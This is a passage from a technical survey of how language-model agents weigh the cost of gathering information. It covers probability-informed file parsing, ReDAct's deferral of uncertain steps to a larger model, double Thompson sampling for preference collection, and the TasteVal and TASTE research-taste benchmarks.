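In the third setting, the agent must load a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip a row at the top. It can test one of these at a time or just run its code. A network with only 4.4 million parameters predicts each property from the file's name with 67% accuracy, which is about as high as the randomness in the data allows. If the three guesses were independent, all three would be right about 30% of the time.

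| Setting | Method | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Never look up | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Questions | Always look up | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Questions | Ordinary prompt | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Questions | Prompt with probabilities | 51.2% | 0.293 |
| Files | Ordinary prompt | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Files | Prompt with probabilities | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Files | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 0.259 |
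| Files | Reinforcement learning with probabilities | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The gains in reward are small, at 3% to 5%, but the change in behaviour is clearer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested something before running its code, however large the penalty for testing. With probabilities in the prompt, it more often ran the code first when the penalty for a failed attempt was small. It answered slightly fewer file questions correctly, but it lost less reward to testing, which more than made up for this.

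The file predictor gives a separate distribution for each property, which is enough if the properties are independent given the file's name. If semicolons usually came with single quotation marks, testing one would also provide information about the other, and an agent with only the separate distributions would run tests it did not need.

### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

An agent can also pay for a better decision. In Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, a cheap language model proposes each action, and a more expensive one takes over for that step if the cheap model's uncertainty is above a threshold. Their best measure of uncertainty was

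$$u = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

the average log loss that the cheap model assigns to the $L$ pieces of text in its own proposed action, where $x$ is the prompt. They set the threshold on 100 practice episodes so that the expensive model would take about five steps in each. The measure does not have to be calibrated for this. It only has to rank the steps well.

The main test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with 400 episodes of up to 50 steps.

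| Agent | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random steps passed to Qwen3-480B | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Uncertain steps passed to Qwen3-480B | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Qwen3-480B alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Passing about 15% of steps to the larger model was enough to match its performance at less than a third of its cost. But deferring steps at random achieved almost three-quarters of the improvement, and the difference from the uncertainty rule is within the margin of error for this pair of models. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that the uncertainty rule also beat random deferral with other pairs. In MiniGrid, a simple maze with a locked door, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 85.5% of episodes alone and 95% when GPT-5.2 took its uncertain steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 99%.

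A smaller model's uncertainty about an action is an imperfect guide to whether deferring to a larger model would help. If two doors lead to the same room, the smaller model may be uncertain which to choose, even though the choice doesn't affect the outcome. It may also be confident and wrong. On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in an episode, often after the smaller model had already gone wrong. A rule based on the value of information would also estimate how much the larger model was likely to improve the result, and it might defer earlier.

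### Choosing which answers people compare

Human feedback also costs money to collect. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then use it to improve a language model. The 2024 paper *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* treats the choice of which answers to show people as an exploration problem. Its best agent represents uncertainty about the reward model with an epistemic neural network and picks each pair of answers by double Thompson sampling. It draws one plausible reward function and takes the answer with the highest reward, then keeps drawing reward functions until one gives a different answer the highest reward.

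Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. They agree that answer A is worth 1 and that answers C and D are worth −2, but one values answer B at 3 and the other at −1. In the usual model, a person prefers B to A with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}},$$

which is 0.88 under the first function and 0.12 under the second. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, and a single comparison moves the probability of the right function from 0.5 to 0.88. The choice between C and D is just as hard to predict, but both functions give it a probability of 0.5, so the result would reveal nothing. An agent that looked only for unpredictable comparisons could not tell these pairs apart.

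In the paper's experiments, this agent reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than agents that did not explore deliberately, and both the uncertainty estimates and the exploration rule mattered. A simulator supplied the preferences, which made long experiments practical but left out much of the inconsistency of real people. Jeon and Van Roy's version of information-directed sampling also weighs what is lost by asking each question against what the answer would reveal.

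### Choosing experiments

Research poses the same problem on a larger scale, because each experiment uses part of a budget and affects which one to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well language models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

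If the baseline needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The failures on simple bandits are therefore a poor guide to how well current models gather information.

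A high multiplier is still only indirect evidence about calibration, because it does not depend on any stated probability. An agent can use its budget well because it knows which techniques usually work, just as greedy choice can do well when its estimates are good from the start. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found none with a truly new component. In the more successful runs, most submissions combined known methods. Mistakes were also easy to discover, because the model received an accurate score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two earlier Claude models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

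In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which leaves it open to the optimizer's curse when it picks the best of several changes.

They also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The error measure divides each miss by the typical change between earlier scores in the same run. Predicting that each score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.608, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of this gap. The models gave a single number for each experiment, so the test cannot show whether their confidence matches their accuracy. To test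 that, they would have to give probabilities, such as the chance that each experiment will beat the current best. Joint forecasts for related experiments would also show whether a model correctly judges how one result should change its prediction for the next.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark instead compares models' preferences between research proposals with those of experienced AI safety researchers. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and an estimated 77% of researchers' judgements agree with its labels. TASTE covers the choice of what to study, which TasteVal leaves out, but it measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better results.
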